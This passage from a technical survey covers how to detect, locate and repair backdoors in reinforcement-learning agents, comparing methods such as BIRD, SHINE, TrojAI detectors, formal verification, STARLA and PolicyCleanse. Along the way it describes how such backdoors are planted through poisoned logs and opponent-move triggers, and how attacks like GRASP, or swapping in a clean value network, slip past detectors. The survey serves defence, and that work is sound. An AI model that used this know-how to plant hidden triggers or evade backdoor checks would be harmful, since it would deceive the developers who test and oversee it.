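Neural Cleanse, a method developed for image classifiers, treats this search as an optimisation problem. It represents a trigger as a mask m, which selects pixels, and a pattern Δ, which replaces them. The triggered image is

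(1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ,

where ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For each possible output, the method looks for the smallest mask that makes the network give that output for a whole sample of images. If one output needs a much smaller mask than the others, the network may have a backdoor leading to it.

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each output, which for an agent means each action. Seaquest's 18 actions require 18 searches, and continuous motor commands can't be listed. The method also assumes that the trigger always leads to the same output. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues showed in *TrojDRL* that backdoors without a fixed target action can get past defences built on that assumption, which may be why Neural Cleanse did so badly against BAFFLE.

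The size of the mask can mislead in other ways. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme on finding backdoors, reports that clean image classifiers often had "natural" triggers, which caused many false alarms. An attack called GRASP also evaded searches of this kind by making the network's output change more gradually around triggered inputs, so that the gradient no longer led to the trigger.

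Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, take advantage of the corrupted values. If the attacker gave the bad action a high reward whenever the trigger was present, the network should assign a high value to triggered states. BIRD therefore looks for a small change to the input that raises the agent's own value estimates. For a greedy Q-network, it would maximise

average of max Q(s+Δ, a) − λ₁ × (size of Δ) − λ₂ × (roughness of Δ),

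where the average runs over states the agent visits. The size is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of Δ, so the search prefers a compact patch to scattered noise. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

BIRD samples changes from a probability distribution, observes the resulting values and shifts the distribution towards the changes that raise them. It does not follow the value network's gradient because such a search could find noise that inflates the estimates without affecting the agent's actions.

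The search returns some Δ for every agent, clean or poisoned, so BIRD then tests its effect. It runs the agent in a clean environment with Δ added to every observation and computes

φ = (average reward with Δ − average reward without Δ) / (largest possible difference in reward).

A change that raises the estimated value should leave a clean agent's real reward about the same or improve it, but should make a poisoned agent's real reward collapse. BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. Because the method checks estimated value against real reward, the tester needs a clean environment as well as the policy and its value network, but not the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

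Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on nine combinations of task and attack, with five poisoned and five clean agents in each. On three of the combinations, they also tried judging agents by the size of the reconstructed trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Reward test | Trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert, an Atari game | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| StarCraft battles with a team of agents | 1.000 | 0.347 |
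| You-Shall-Not-Pass, a two-player contest | 0.667 | 0.263 |

With ten agents, a score of 0.909 means that BIRD caught all five poisoned agents and also flagged one clean agent. Flagging all ten would score 0.667, and BIRD did no better than that in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The trigger-size test did worse than flagging every agent in all three tasks, even with a carefully tuned threshold.

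The reconstructed trigger also helped repair agents. Chen and colleagues reset the neurons it activated most strongly, then retrained the agent with the trigger present. On Qbert, the average score under the attacker's real trigger rose from 150 to 12,694, close to the normal 13,488. Fine-tuning in the clean environment alone raised the score only to 173.

BIRD may work less well on poisoned logs, because its search relies on the trigger raising the value. Suppose a robot earns about 3 per step, so an ordinary state is worth about 300 at γ = 0.99. If BAFFLE assigns a reward of 3.5 to the false records and leaves their next states unchanged, a triggered state is worth only about 0.5 more than an ordinary one, a difference of less than 0.2% that gives the search little to detect. SleeperNets sets rewards that give the attacker's chosen action a value of 1 in every triggered state, so in a game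 where ordinary states are worth 50, a search for high values would move away from the trigger.

BIRD's threshold is also so strict that it would miss a backdoor that halved the reward, although Chen and colleagues recommend a different threshold for agents that perform poorly to begin with.

Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who publishes an agent with separate policy and value networks could evade BIRD by replacing the poisoned value network with a clean one. This would not work with a greedy Q-network, where the values determine the actions and replacing them would remove the backdoor.

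### Working back from failed runs

Some testers have no clean environment. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent is already deployed where the attacker sometimes shows the trigger, and that the tester has records of the agent's runs. The method searches the failed runs for the cause.

It first trains a model to predict each run's total reward from its states and actions, weighting each step by its importance to the prediction. In failed runs, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

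SHINE then learns a single mask for the selected states that hides as many features as possible while keeping the agent's actions nearly the same. The features that remain visible determine the actions, and their average values form the reconstructed trigger. For triggers that alter the observation, SHINE discards any candidate that covers too much of the state, for example more than 5%.

Yuan and colleagues scored the reconstructed triggers against the real ones, with 1 again being a perfect match. SHINE scored 0.998 on both Pong and Space Invaders, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.268 and 0.217. The best alternative, a newer method for image classifiers called FeatureRE, came much closer to SHINE, with 0.936 and 0.927. SHINE needed only 20 failed runs and still worked when the trigger appeared on 10% of steps.

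They then retrained the agents to ignore the trigger. On Space Invaders, this raised the average score with the trigger sometimes present from 108 to 833, while ordinary retraining in the same environment raised it to 639. The score without the trigger also rose, from 685 to 835, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra training.

SHINE might also help with an error region that has no trigger. If a car fails whenever it skids, the first stage could identify the skid and the second could show which readings the network relied on. However, a skid affects many readings at once, so SHINE might discard them because of its size limit. Ordinary training faults also cause failed runs, so finding the features behind a failure doesn't show that anyone planted it.

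SHINE's main limitation is that it needs records of a failure that has already happened. A developer checking an agent before deployment has no such records unless a simulator can produce them.

### Classifiers that judge the whole network

A tester can also check whether the network resembles known poisoned ones, without searching for a trigger. The TrojAI programme ran competitions on this problem. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* supplied agents labelled clean or poisoned, which teams used to build detectors.

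Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, look for signs of the backdoor in ordinary states. For a Q-network, the equivalent of their method would begin with the Jacobian, which is a table of the derivatives

∂Q(s,a)/∂sⱼ.

Each entry of the Q-network's Jacobian measures how much the value of one action would change if one input changed slightly. Acharya and colleagues studied agents with separate policy and value networks, so they took the derivatives of both. They added a measure of how undecided the agent was between actions, then trained a classifier on these features, using the labelled agents.

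Reese and colleagues illustrate the idea with LavaWorld, where the backdoor makes the agent walk into lava. In their example, lava ahead counts against moving forward for a clean agent but not for a poisoned one, even without the trigger, presumably because the agent uses the same weights with and without the trigger. A backdoor whose bad action was less related to ordinary play might leave weaker signs.

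The method reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned agent a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Randomized LavaWorld it reached 0.98 without any adjustment. Such transfer is useful when examples are scarce, as they were at the start of the Randomized LavaWorld round, when participants had just one example agent (Majurski, 2023, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*). The two environments are similar, though, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would transfer to a different kind of task.

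Reese and colleagues report results for three of the reinforcement-learning rounds.

| Environment | Date | Agents judged | Detectors included | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | August 2023 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | September 2024 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | October 2024 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages exclude detectors that missed a performance threshold, so a typical entry would have done worse. Still, several independent teams could tell clean agents from poisoned ones, even when the trigger was a natural pattern.

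Detectors made more errors on agents that did better on the ordinary task. In Colorful Memory, they judged 95% of the less successful agents correctly but only 85% of the most successful. In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 94% for agents with lower success rates and 84% for those with higher rates. An attacker who trains an agent carefully and publishes only the best version may therefore be harder to catch than these averages suggest. Twelve of the 17 detectors misjudged one Colorful Memory agent with a particular wall pattern.

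Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, point out that few users have the resources to train the roughly 300 example agents that a TrojAI round provides. In offline learning, a developer who distrusts the log also has no clean data for training the clean examples. The poisoned examples would cover only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate. All the agents in these competitions learned online.

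These classifiers can flag a network as suspect, but they don't show which states to investigate. A developer who gets a positive result can reject the agent, but needs another method to find out what it does wrong.

### Unusual activity inside the network

Vyas and colleagues instead look for suspect inputs by monitoring the network's neurons while the agent runs. They trained a poisoned PPO agent on a version of LavaWorld in which the trigger is a cross of lava squares. Checking the input for foreign objects can't reveal this trigger, because lava squares are a normal part of the game.

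A separate Breakout test used a missing brick as the trigger. The projection defence, which Gong and colleagues had also tried, left the missing brick in the image, so the backdoor still worked. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent had.

To build the activation detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 runs without the trigger. For each neuron, they found the range that contained all but the lowest 2% and highest 2% of its activations. During a new run, the detector counts activations outside these ranges and flags the run if the count passes a threshold. In its best configuration, it caught 92% of the runs with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

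The detector learns from clean runs alone, but Vyas and colleagues used triggered runs to choose its best configuration. They tried nine combinations of upper and lower limits with 80 thresholds each. A user who had never seen the trigger would have to pick one of these 720 settings without triggered runs to test them on.

A 3% false-alarm rate could also be a problem in practice. If the trigger appears once in 10,000 runs, the detector will raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent slow down, but not if a person has to take over each time.

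*PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a method for flagging individual time steps instead of whole runs. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. In the paper's plots of the network's internal features, backdoored steps are clearly separate from normal ones.

Before deployment, an activation detector is useful only if the tester can supply suspicious inputs, such as candidates from a trigger search. Its results may also depend on the learning algorithm. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering on offline agents, and it worked perfectly on some and failed completely on others. A rare but legitimate situation can also produce unusual activations, so an alarm is a reason to inspect the input but only weak evidence of poisoning.

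### Splitting the input space into boxes

Formal verification can check whether a rule holds for every input in a chosen range, including inputs nobody has recorded, but someone must first specify the rule. Lower and upper limits on each input variable define a box. The verifier passes these limits through the network layer by layer to obtain a range for each action's Q-value. If at least one permitted action's range lies entirely above the range of every forbidden action, the greedy action obeys the rule throughout the box.

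Consider a Q-network with one input, x, which measures how close an obstacle is, from 0 (far) to 1 (touching). The rule is that braking must always have a higher value than driving on. The network computes

Q(brake) = x + 0.6

Q(drive) = x + 8 × max(0, x − 0.9).

The last term represents a planted error, which makes "drive" the greedy action when x exceeds 0.975. Over the full range, Q(brake) lies between 0.6 and 1.6, and Q(drive) between 0 and 1.8. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle whether the rule holds, and the verifier cuts the box in half. In the lower half, Q(brake) is at least 0.6 and Q(drive) is at most 0.5, so the rule holds there. The verifier keeps halving any part that is still undecided. After six cuts, the result is as follows.

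| Range of x | Q(brake) | Q(drive) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.969 (five boxes) | higher in every box | lower in every box | Safe |
| 0.969 to 0.984 | 1.57 to 1.58 | 1.52 to 1.66 | Undecided |
| 0.984 to 1 | 1.58 to 1.60 | 1.66 to 1.80 | Unsafe |

The verifier has now located the error region and shown that it covers between 1.6% and 3.1% of the input range. The true figure is 2.5%, and further cuts would narrow these bounds.

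*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) organises this process as a tree search, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) applies the approach to a surgical robot. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes ProVe, a tool that reports the share of the input space in which a policy breaks a rule. ProVe needs the network's weights but no model of the environment.

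*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for computing the exact share of inputs that break a rule. The method uses an existing verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any that break the rule and any that obey it. If a box contains both, the method splits it and checks each part in the same way. In a toy network with two input variables, on a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points (87.7%) broke the rule.

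They also proved that exact counting is #P-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it, and it is impractical for even moderately large networks. They developed a faster method that gives a lower limit on the share of violations, correct with a stated probability. The method repeatedly splits the space in two and keeps one half at random until the remainder is small enough to count exactly, then scales up the result.

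The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and scores five possible manoeuvres, much as a small Q-network would. A standard Atari Q-network takes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. Halving the range of each input once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but for Atari the number of boxes has more than 8,000 digits. The cuts can be chosen more cleverly, but this approach is realistic only for agents with a few sensor readings.

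A share doesn't tell a developer where the violations are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore list the boxes themselves. They describe the method for safe regions and note that it works for unsafe ones too. To save time, it estimates the range of outputs in each box from n random inputs. If all n obey the rule, then with probability

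1 − Rⁿ

at least a fraction R of the box is safe. With 919 samples, for example, a tester can be 99% confident that at least 99.5% of the box is safe.

The remaining 0.5% is a serious gap when someone may have planted the error. If a trigger region fills one part in 8,000 of a box, 919 random samples have only an 11% chance of hitting it, so the method would probably mark the whole box as safe. Its guarantee would still be correct, because far more than 99.5% of the box is safe. For a tester who suspects poisoning, a verifier that computes guaranteed limits, as in the braking example, is a better choice, even though it can handle fewer inputs.

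The choice of rule and box matters as much as the method. BAFFLE's trigger uses ordinary velocity readings, so a box that covers the robot's normal ranges would include it. But no simple rule separates good motor commands from bad ones for a hopping robot, so the verifier might have nothing to check. Boxes also include combinations of readings that could never occur naturally, and a verifier may report violations for them. If the sensors are trustworthy, a developer could dismiss these as false alarms, but an attacker who can tamper with the sensors could use the same combinations as triggers.

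## Searching for failures by running the policy in a simulator

Formal verification needs a written rule and a network with few inputs. With a simulator, a tester can check larger networks without specifying the right action in advance. The tester puts the agent in a chosen state and records the reward and next state that its preferred action produces. In the two-state task, the poisoned network assigns turning left in s2 a value of 1.4, but one simulated left turn ends the run with a reward of −1. The simulator has to be independent of the suspect log, because a simulator learned from that log could reproduce the false records.

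A bad run shows that the policy made a mistake, but not where. From s1, the poisoned agent earns −0.9 instead of 0.9, although its mistake is in s2. To locate a mistake, the tester can return to each state in the run, force a different action there and let the policy finish. This method can identify the wrong state. Suppose the certain reward in s0 were 0.5 instead of 1. A good agent would then move to s1, because it could earn 0.81 that way. But the poisoned agent goes on to turn left in s2 and earns −0.81, so taking the 0.5 looks better. The tester can avoid this error by starting at the end of the run, correcting the last mistake and working backwards.

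Unsafe states are easier to test for, since the tester only has to count how often the agent reaches one. Simulations take time, so the tester has to choose carefully which runs to simulate.

### STARLA: breeding runs that fail

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a search method tested on deep Q-learning agents. STARLA looks for runs that enter an unsafe state, whatever their total reward, since a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and score well. It needs a simulator, some records of the agent's runs and access to its Q-values, but not the network's weights.

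STARLA begins by grouping states in which the network gives similar Q-values. It divides each value by a number d and rounds up. Two states s and x belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s,a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(x,a)/d⌉ for every action a.

With d = 5, a state whose two actions have values of 12.3 and 14.8 becomes (3, 3), and so does a state with values of 11.0 and 13.1. In Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, setting d to 1 reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups.

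A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates how likely a run is to contain a fault. Its input lists which groups occur in the run, but not their order. On Cart-Pole, its accuracy was 63% at d = 0.005, 97% at d = 1 and 77% at d = 100. If d is too small, few runs have any groups in common, and if it is too large, safe and dangerous states fall into the same group. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the accuracy was 99% with only 93 groups.

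STARLA trained the Cart-Pole forest on 1,500 runs of the finished agent from random starting states and 611 runs from the agent's training. The training runs provide more examples of faults because an agent fails more often while it is still learning. STARLA takes more of them from late in training, when the agent behaved more like the finished one.

The search itself is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of runs, recombines and alters them for up to ten generations, and retains the ones that score best. It tries to minimise three quantities:

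- The run's total reward, since failures often earn less.
- One minus the predicted probability of a fault, which can pick out dangerous runs with high rewards.
- The average gap between the probability of the agent's chosen action and that of its next choice. Where the gap is small, a slight change to the state may change the action.

The algorithm retains the best runs on each measure separately instead of looking for a compromise between them.

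STARLA recombines runs through crossover. It cuts one run at a random point, finds another that passes through the same group of states, and swaps everything after the cut. It doesn't simulate the joined runs at this stage, which saves a lot of time. Mutation, which is rarer, slightly changes one state, such as the angle of the pole or the brightness of a camera image, and simulates the rest of the run from there.

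STARLA ends by simulating the most promising runs to check that they fail. If the agent departs from the planned actions, the method shows it the planned state instead of the real one, and discards the run if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend these swaps as similar to sensor noise, and report that in 94% of cases on Cart-Pole the two states had a cosine distance below 0.25. That is a loose standard, because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two state vectors and ignores differences in their magnitude. Some of the failures may therefore occur only when the agent sees something other than its true state. A tester could check this by rerunning them without the swaps.

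### What STARLA found

Both agents learned online. A fault was the cart moving more than 2.4 units from the centre on Cart-Pole, or the car crossing the left edge on Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues gave STARLA and random testing the same number of simulated runs. They made the comparison twice, once for a tester who already has the initial random runs and once for a tester who has to generate them. The results are averages.

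| Task | Initial runs | Simulated runs | Failures, random | Failures, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

The gains are statistically significant but modest, and the faults were easy to find because a third of the random Cart-Pole runs and 13% of the random Mountain Car runs failed. We can infer little from this about how STARLA would do on an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs.

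The failed runs found by the search can also help describe a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate STARLA's failed runs from successful random ones, and read rules off the branches. One Cart-Pole rule predicts failure if the run includes two groups of states near the right edge with the pole leaning sharply right, and doesn't include a group farther from the edge with a smaller lean. In the first two groups, the agent has to push right to save the pole and so runs out of track. The rule therefore describes states where it is already too late to prevent the failure, and the developer still has to work backwards to find the bad decision.

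The rules had a median precision of 98.75% on Cart-Pole and 96.25% on Mountain Car. However, all the failed runs came from STARLA and all the successful ones from random testing, so the trees may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart.

### Starting where failure is close

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for dangerous states in the environment before running the agent. Their search tries one action after another, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a route that completes the task. They call the states on this route where the search had to backtrack "boundary states". In a boundary state the agent can still succeed, but at least one action leads to a state from which no policy can avoid failure.

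If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action. To see every outcome whose probability is at least p, with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, or 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9.

The tester then replays the route up to a boundary state, lets the agent take over, and counts how often it reaches an unsafe state within 40 steps. Other tests start slightly earlier or later on the route, or try every short combination of actions just before the boundary. Tappler and colleagues applied this to deep Q-learning agents that had trained on 80,000 runs of Super Mario Bros. An agent with two actions failed about 10% of the basic tests, and the agent with the most actions failed about 38%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary exposed failures that the basic tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training had taken days on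 a cluster.

They also measured lost reward. A genetic algorithm varied the successful route to produce many other action sequences. The agent took over at points along these sequences, and the tester compared its reward with what continuing the sequence would have earned. This is close to the definition of an error region by lost value, with the sequence used in place of the best policy.

This method is useful for a suspect Q-network mainly because boundary states depend only on the environment, so false records in the log can't hide them. But the tests cover only states near the routes the search has found. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that a successful route may be hard to find in a complex environment and may not pass near every danger.

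### Varying what happens during the run

Adaptive stress testing varies the disturbances the agent meets during a run, such as gusts of wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. A second learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each step to try to make the agent fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment, so a failure under more likely disturbances is more informative.

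*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns only how likely each disturbance was and whether the system has failed. If a run ends safely, the standard method also subtracts the miss distance from its score, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). A run in which two aircraft pass 200 metres apart then scores better than one in which they pass 2 kilometres apart, so the search can improve before it finds a collision.

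Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and found likely sequences of events that lead to near mid-air collisions between two or three aircraft. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures more efficiently than Monte Carlo tree search did.

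A differential version runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. A developer could also use it to compare a suspect agent with one trained without a particular contributor's records. The comparison would exclude faults common to both agents, leaving those that the contributor's data may have caused. Favoring likely sequences is less helpful here, since an attacker will usually choose a trigger because it is unlikely.

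### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents that failed too rarely for a predictor to learn from their failures. One agent, trained for 300,000 runs to keep a simulated humanoid body standing, fell about once in every 110,000 runs. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used the runs from those versions to train a network to predict failure from the starting position. To test the final agent, they drew many random starting positions, simulated the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

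The table gives the median number of simulated runs needed to find a failure, across five agents for each task.

| Task | Random starts | Learned predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a race track | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Standing humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

On the humanoid task, retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took about 10,000 runs to find a failure, so the predictor had done more than memorize past failures.

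The method assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is

g(x) × h(θ),

where g measures how difficult the start x is and h how weak the agent θ is. If a weak agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples from which to learn g. The tester only needs to rank the starts, so an error in h does no harm. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inadequate if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions.

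### The methods of 2026

Recent work has improved the predictors and checked the searches more strictly. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model on the records of an agent's training. The model learns how the environment changes and how the agent acts, then predicts several runs from each proposed start. The method averages the predicted chance of failure over these runs to choose which starts to run in the real simulator.

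Each method in the comparison proposed 50 starts. On a parking task, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best alternative predictor and 0.5 for random starts. On a driving task, it found 12.2, compared with 6.8 for the best alternative. On a humanoid task, it found 21.5, compared with 17.6, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also identified two weaknesses in earlier evaluations. First, failures recorded during training can be out of date. When they reran recorded failures from the parking task with the final agent, it succeeded in more than half of them. Second, a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again, so they counted a failure only if its starting conditions were new.

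*FairTest* (2026) adapts the genetic approach to fairness faults. It uses three scores, one of them from a learned predictor, to search for runs in which a system of several agents falls below a fairness threshold.

Random testing is hard to beat on simple tasks. Fuzzing repeatedly changes the starting conditions, usually building on changes that look promising. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave random testing and five fuzzing methods 12 hours each. The best fuzzer, MDPFuzz, found 5,861 distinct failures in a deep Q-learning agent on Mountain Car, while random testing found 5,731. The gap was larger on harder tasks, with 11,945 failures against 8,026 for a walking robot and 291 against 157 in the driving simulator CARLA.

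Many failures can come from a few error regions. In CARLA, the failures MDPFuzz found fell into only two clusters of similar behaviour, while those found by random testing fell into about six. The methods also found failures from mostly different starting states, so a developer learns more by combining several methods than by running one for longer.

Kang and colleagues excluded impossible tasks by counting a failure only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. A developer who uses this check has to train the second policy on different data. Otherwise, that policy might also fail in the planted region, and the failure would be excluded as an impossible task.

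### Gradual faults and hidden ones

None of these studies tested a network trained on a poisoned log. The game, robot and driving agents learned online, and the researchers were looking for ordinary faults. We have to infer from how each method searches how well it would find a planted region.

Most simulator-based search methods rely on runs that come close to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much this matters, by measuring how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. MDPFuzz favors starting states with low rewards. The paper's own method, PRT, ignores rewards and spreads its tests evenly, beginning with the starting states a person would expect to be hardest.

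| Task | Random | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

On Mountain Car, successful runs with low rewards surrounded the failures, so MDPFuzz could follow those runs to the failures. On Cart-Pole, every successful run earned exactly 500, so the reward could not guide the search, and MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing. PRT did well on both, but it depends on the failures being where the task is hard. Lin and colleagues found many failures clustered in such places and others scattered elsewhere. An attacker can plant an error region in an easy part of the task, where PRT may miss it.

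An error region among ordinary states may still give gradual signs, because the network's shared weights spread the error to similar states. A run that passes near the region may lose some reward without failing. For example, if an attacker has erased the examples of recovering from a skid, the car might recover slowly from mild skids and crash only in severe ones. A search that favours slow recoveries would then move towards the crashes.

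A backdoor may have no visible effect until its whole trigger is present. In the earlier example, three sensor readings each match by chance once in 20 tries. If each correct reading lowered the reward a little, a search could find them one at a time, in about 60 tries. If nothing happens until all three match, the search can do no better than guessing, which takes about 8,000 tries on average.

STARLA's three measures would probably all miss such a trigger. The reward stays normal until the trigger is complete, the fault predictor was trained without any triggered runs, and the network may choose the bad action with high certainty. Crossover only rearranges recorded states. Mutation could create a trigger, but only for one step. In Gong and colleagues' tests, scattered single-step triggers did much less damage than a sustained one, so the effect of one step could easily go unnoticed.

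Grouping states by Q-values can also conceal the trigger. Suppose "right" has a Q-value of 9.6 and "left" 9.2 in an ordinary state, and the trigger raises "left" to 9.9. With d = 1, both states map to (10, 10), although the greedy action has changed from "right" to "left". A smaller d would separate them, but on Cart-Pole very small values made the fault predictor much less accurate.

Learned predictors can also miss failures if they are trained on data from the poisoned log. In the two-state task, a world model trained on the false records could learn that turning left earns +1 and leads back to s1. It would then predict a successful run, so the tester would never simulate the real one. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem because their records came from real interaction during training, which an offline Q-network does not have. The developer could save earlier versions of the network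 and run them in a simulator to train a predictor like that of Uesato and colleagues, but this would help only if the planted fault already showed in those versions.

The search also has to be able to produce the trigger. Changing a car's starting position or the weather will never put a white square in the corner of its camera image. A tester can let the search add image patches and alter sensor readings, but this makes the search space much larger, and the score may still not change until a trigger is complete.

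## Searching for the inputs that activate a backdoor

A tester who suspects a backdoor can search for the trigger directly. The search chooses what the agent encounters at each of T steps and tries to make the agent's return as low as possible. If rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, the search maximises the expected value of

−(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), up to step T.

Adaptive stress testing favours likely inputs, but a search for inputs that activate a backdoor does not. Researchers designed the main methods for two-player games, where the inputs are the opponent's moves.

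### Triggers made of an opponent's moves

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) planted backdoors in simulated robots that compete in pairs. The attacker makes an opponent perform the trigger where the agent can observe it, without altering the agent's sensor readings.

The attacker first trains a policy to lose as fast as possible by reversing the reward and adding a constant penalty for every step. Speed matters because the agent's memory of the trigger fades after the opponent stops showing it. In Run to Goal, where two robots race to opposite finish lines, the humanoid trained to lose failed after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for one that did nothing.

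The attacker then records games in which the agent plays normally until the trigger appears and plays to lose afterwards. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to imitate these recordings. The main trigger was an opponent standing still. The table gives the share of games the agent won. The ants are four-legged robots.

| Game | Clean agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
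|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

Longer triggers usually did more damage. In the ant race, the agent won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger, but only 5.0% after a 100-step one. A search therefore has to find the right moves and keep them up for long enough.

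The recordings amount to a poisoned log. However, the network learns by imitation and has no Q-values.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, noticed that an activated BackdooRL agent keeps failing even if its opponent then stands still or moves at random. A tester can therefore try some moves, stop, and watch whether the agent keeps failing. PolicyCleanse trains a second agent, the probing policy, to find moves that activate the backdoor. The suspect agent's weights stay fixed, and the tester doesn't need to see them.

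Each training game has two phases:

- **Performing.** The probing policy moves for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. Its reward at each step is the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed.
- **Observing.** The probing policy stops acting for 50 steps while the tester adds up the suspect agent's rewards. An abnormally low total earns the probing policy 1,000, and any other total costs it 1,000.

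PPO then adjusts the probing policy to earn more, and the next game begins.

For humanoids, "abnormal" means that the agent falls over. For ants, the tester first records 500 totals against an inactive opponent and finds their median. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the totals from that value. A new total counts as abnormal if it is at or below

median − 4 × 1.4826 × MAD.

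The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the totals follow a normal distribution. If the agent usually earns 20 and the MAD is 5, the total has to fall to about −9.7.

The starting position affects whether a trigger works, so Guo and colleagues train a separate probing policy for each of many random starts. They flag the agent if any of these policies finds a trigger. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot, and classified all of them correctly.

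The success rate for a single start was much lower in some cases. For the hardest ant backdoors, only about 11.6% of starts produced a trigger within 2,000 rounds of training. If each start succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k starts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

so a tester would need 38 starts for a 99% chance of catching such an agent. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a clean agent had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each start, 38 starts would flag it 32% of the time.

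To repair the agent, Guo and colleagues search its failed runs for the action that would have earned the most reward from each state. They then train the agent to imitate a mix of these corrected runs and normal ones. The repaired agent won more games against an opponent that used the trigger than agents repaired with Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning method did. Fine-tuning on normal games alone had raised the win rate under the trigger from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass, but lowered it from 9.9% to 5.0% in the humanoid race. The corrected runs probably work better because the agent learns from them what to do when the trigger is present.

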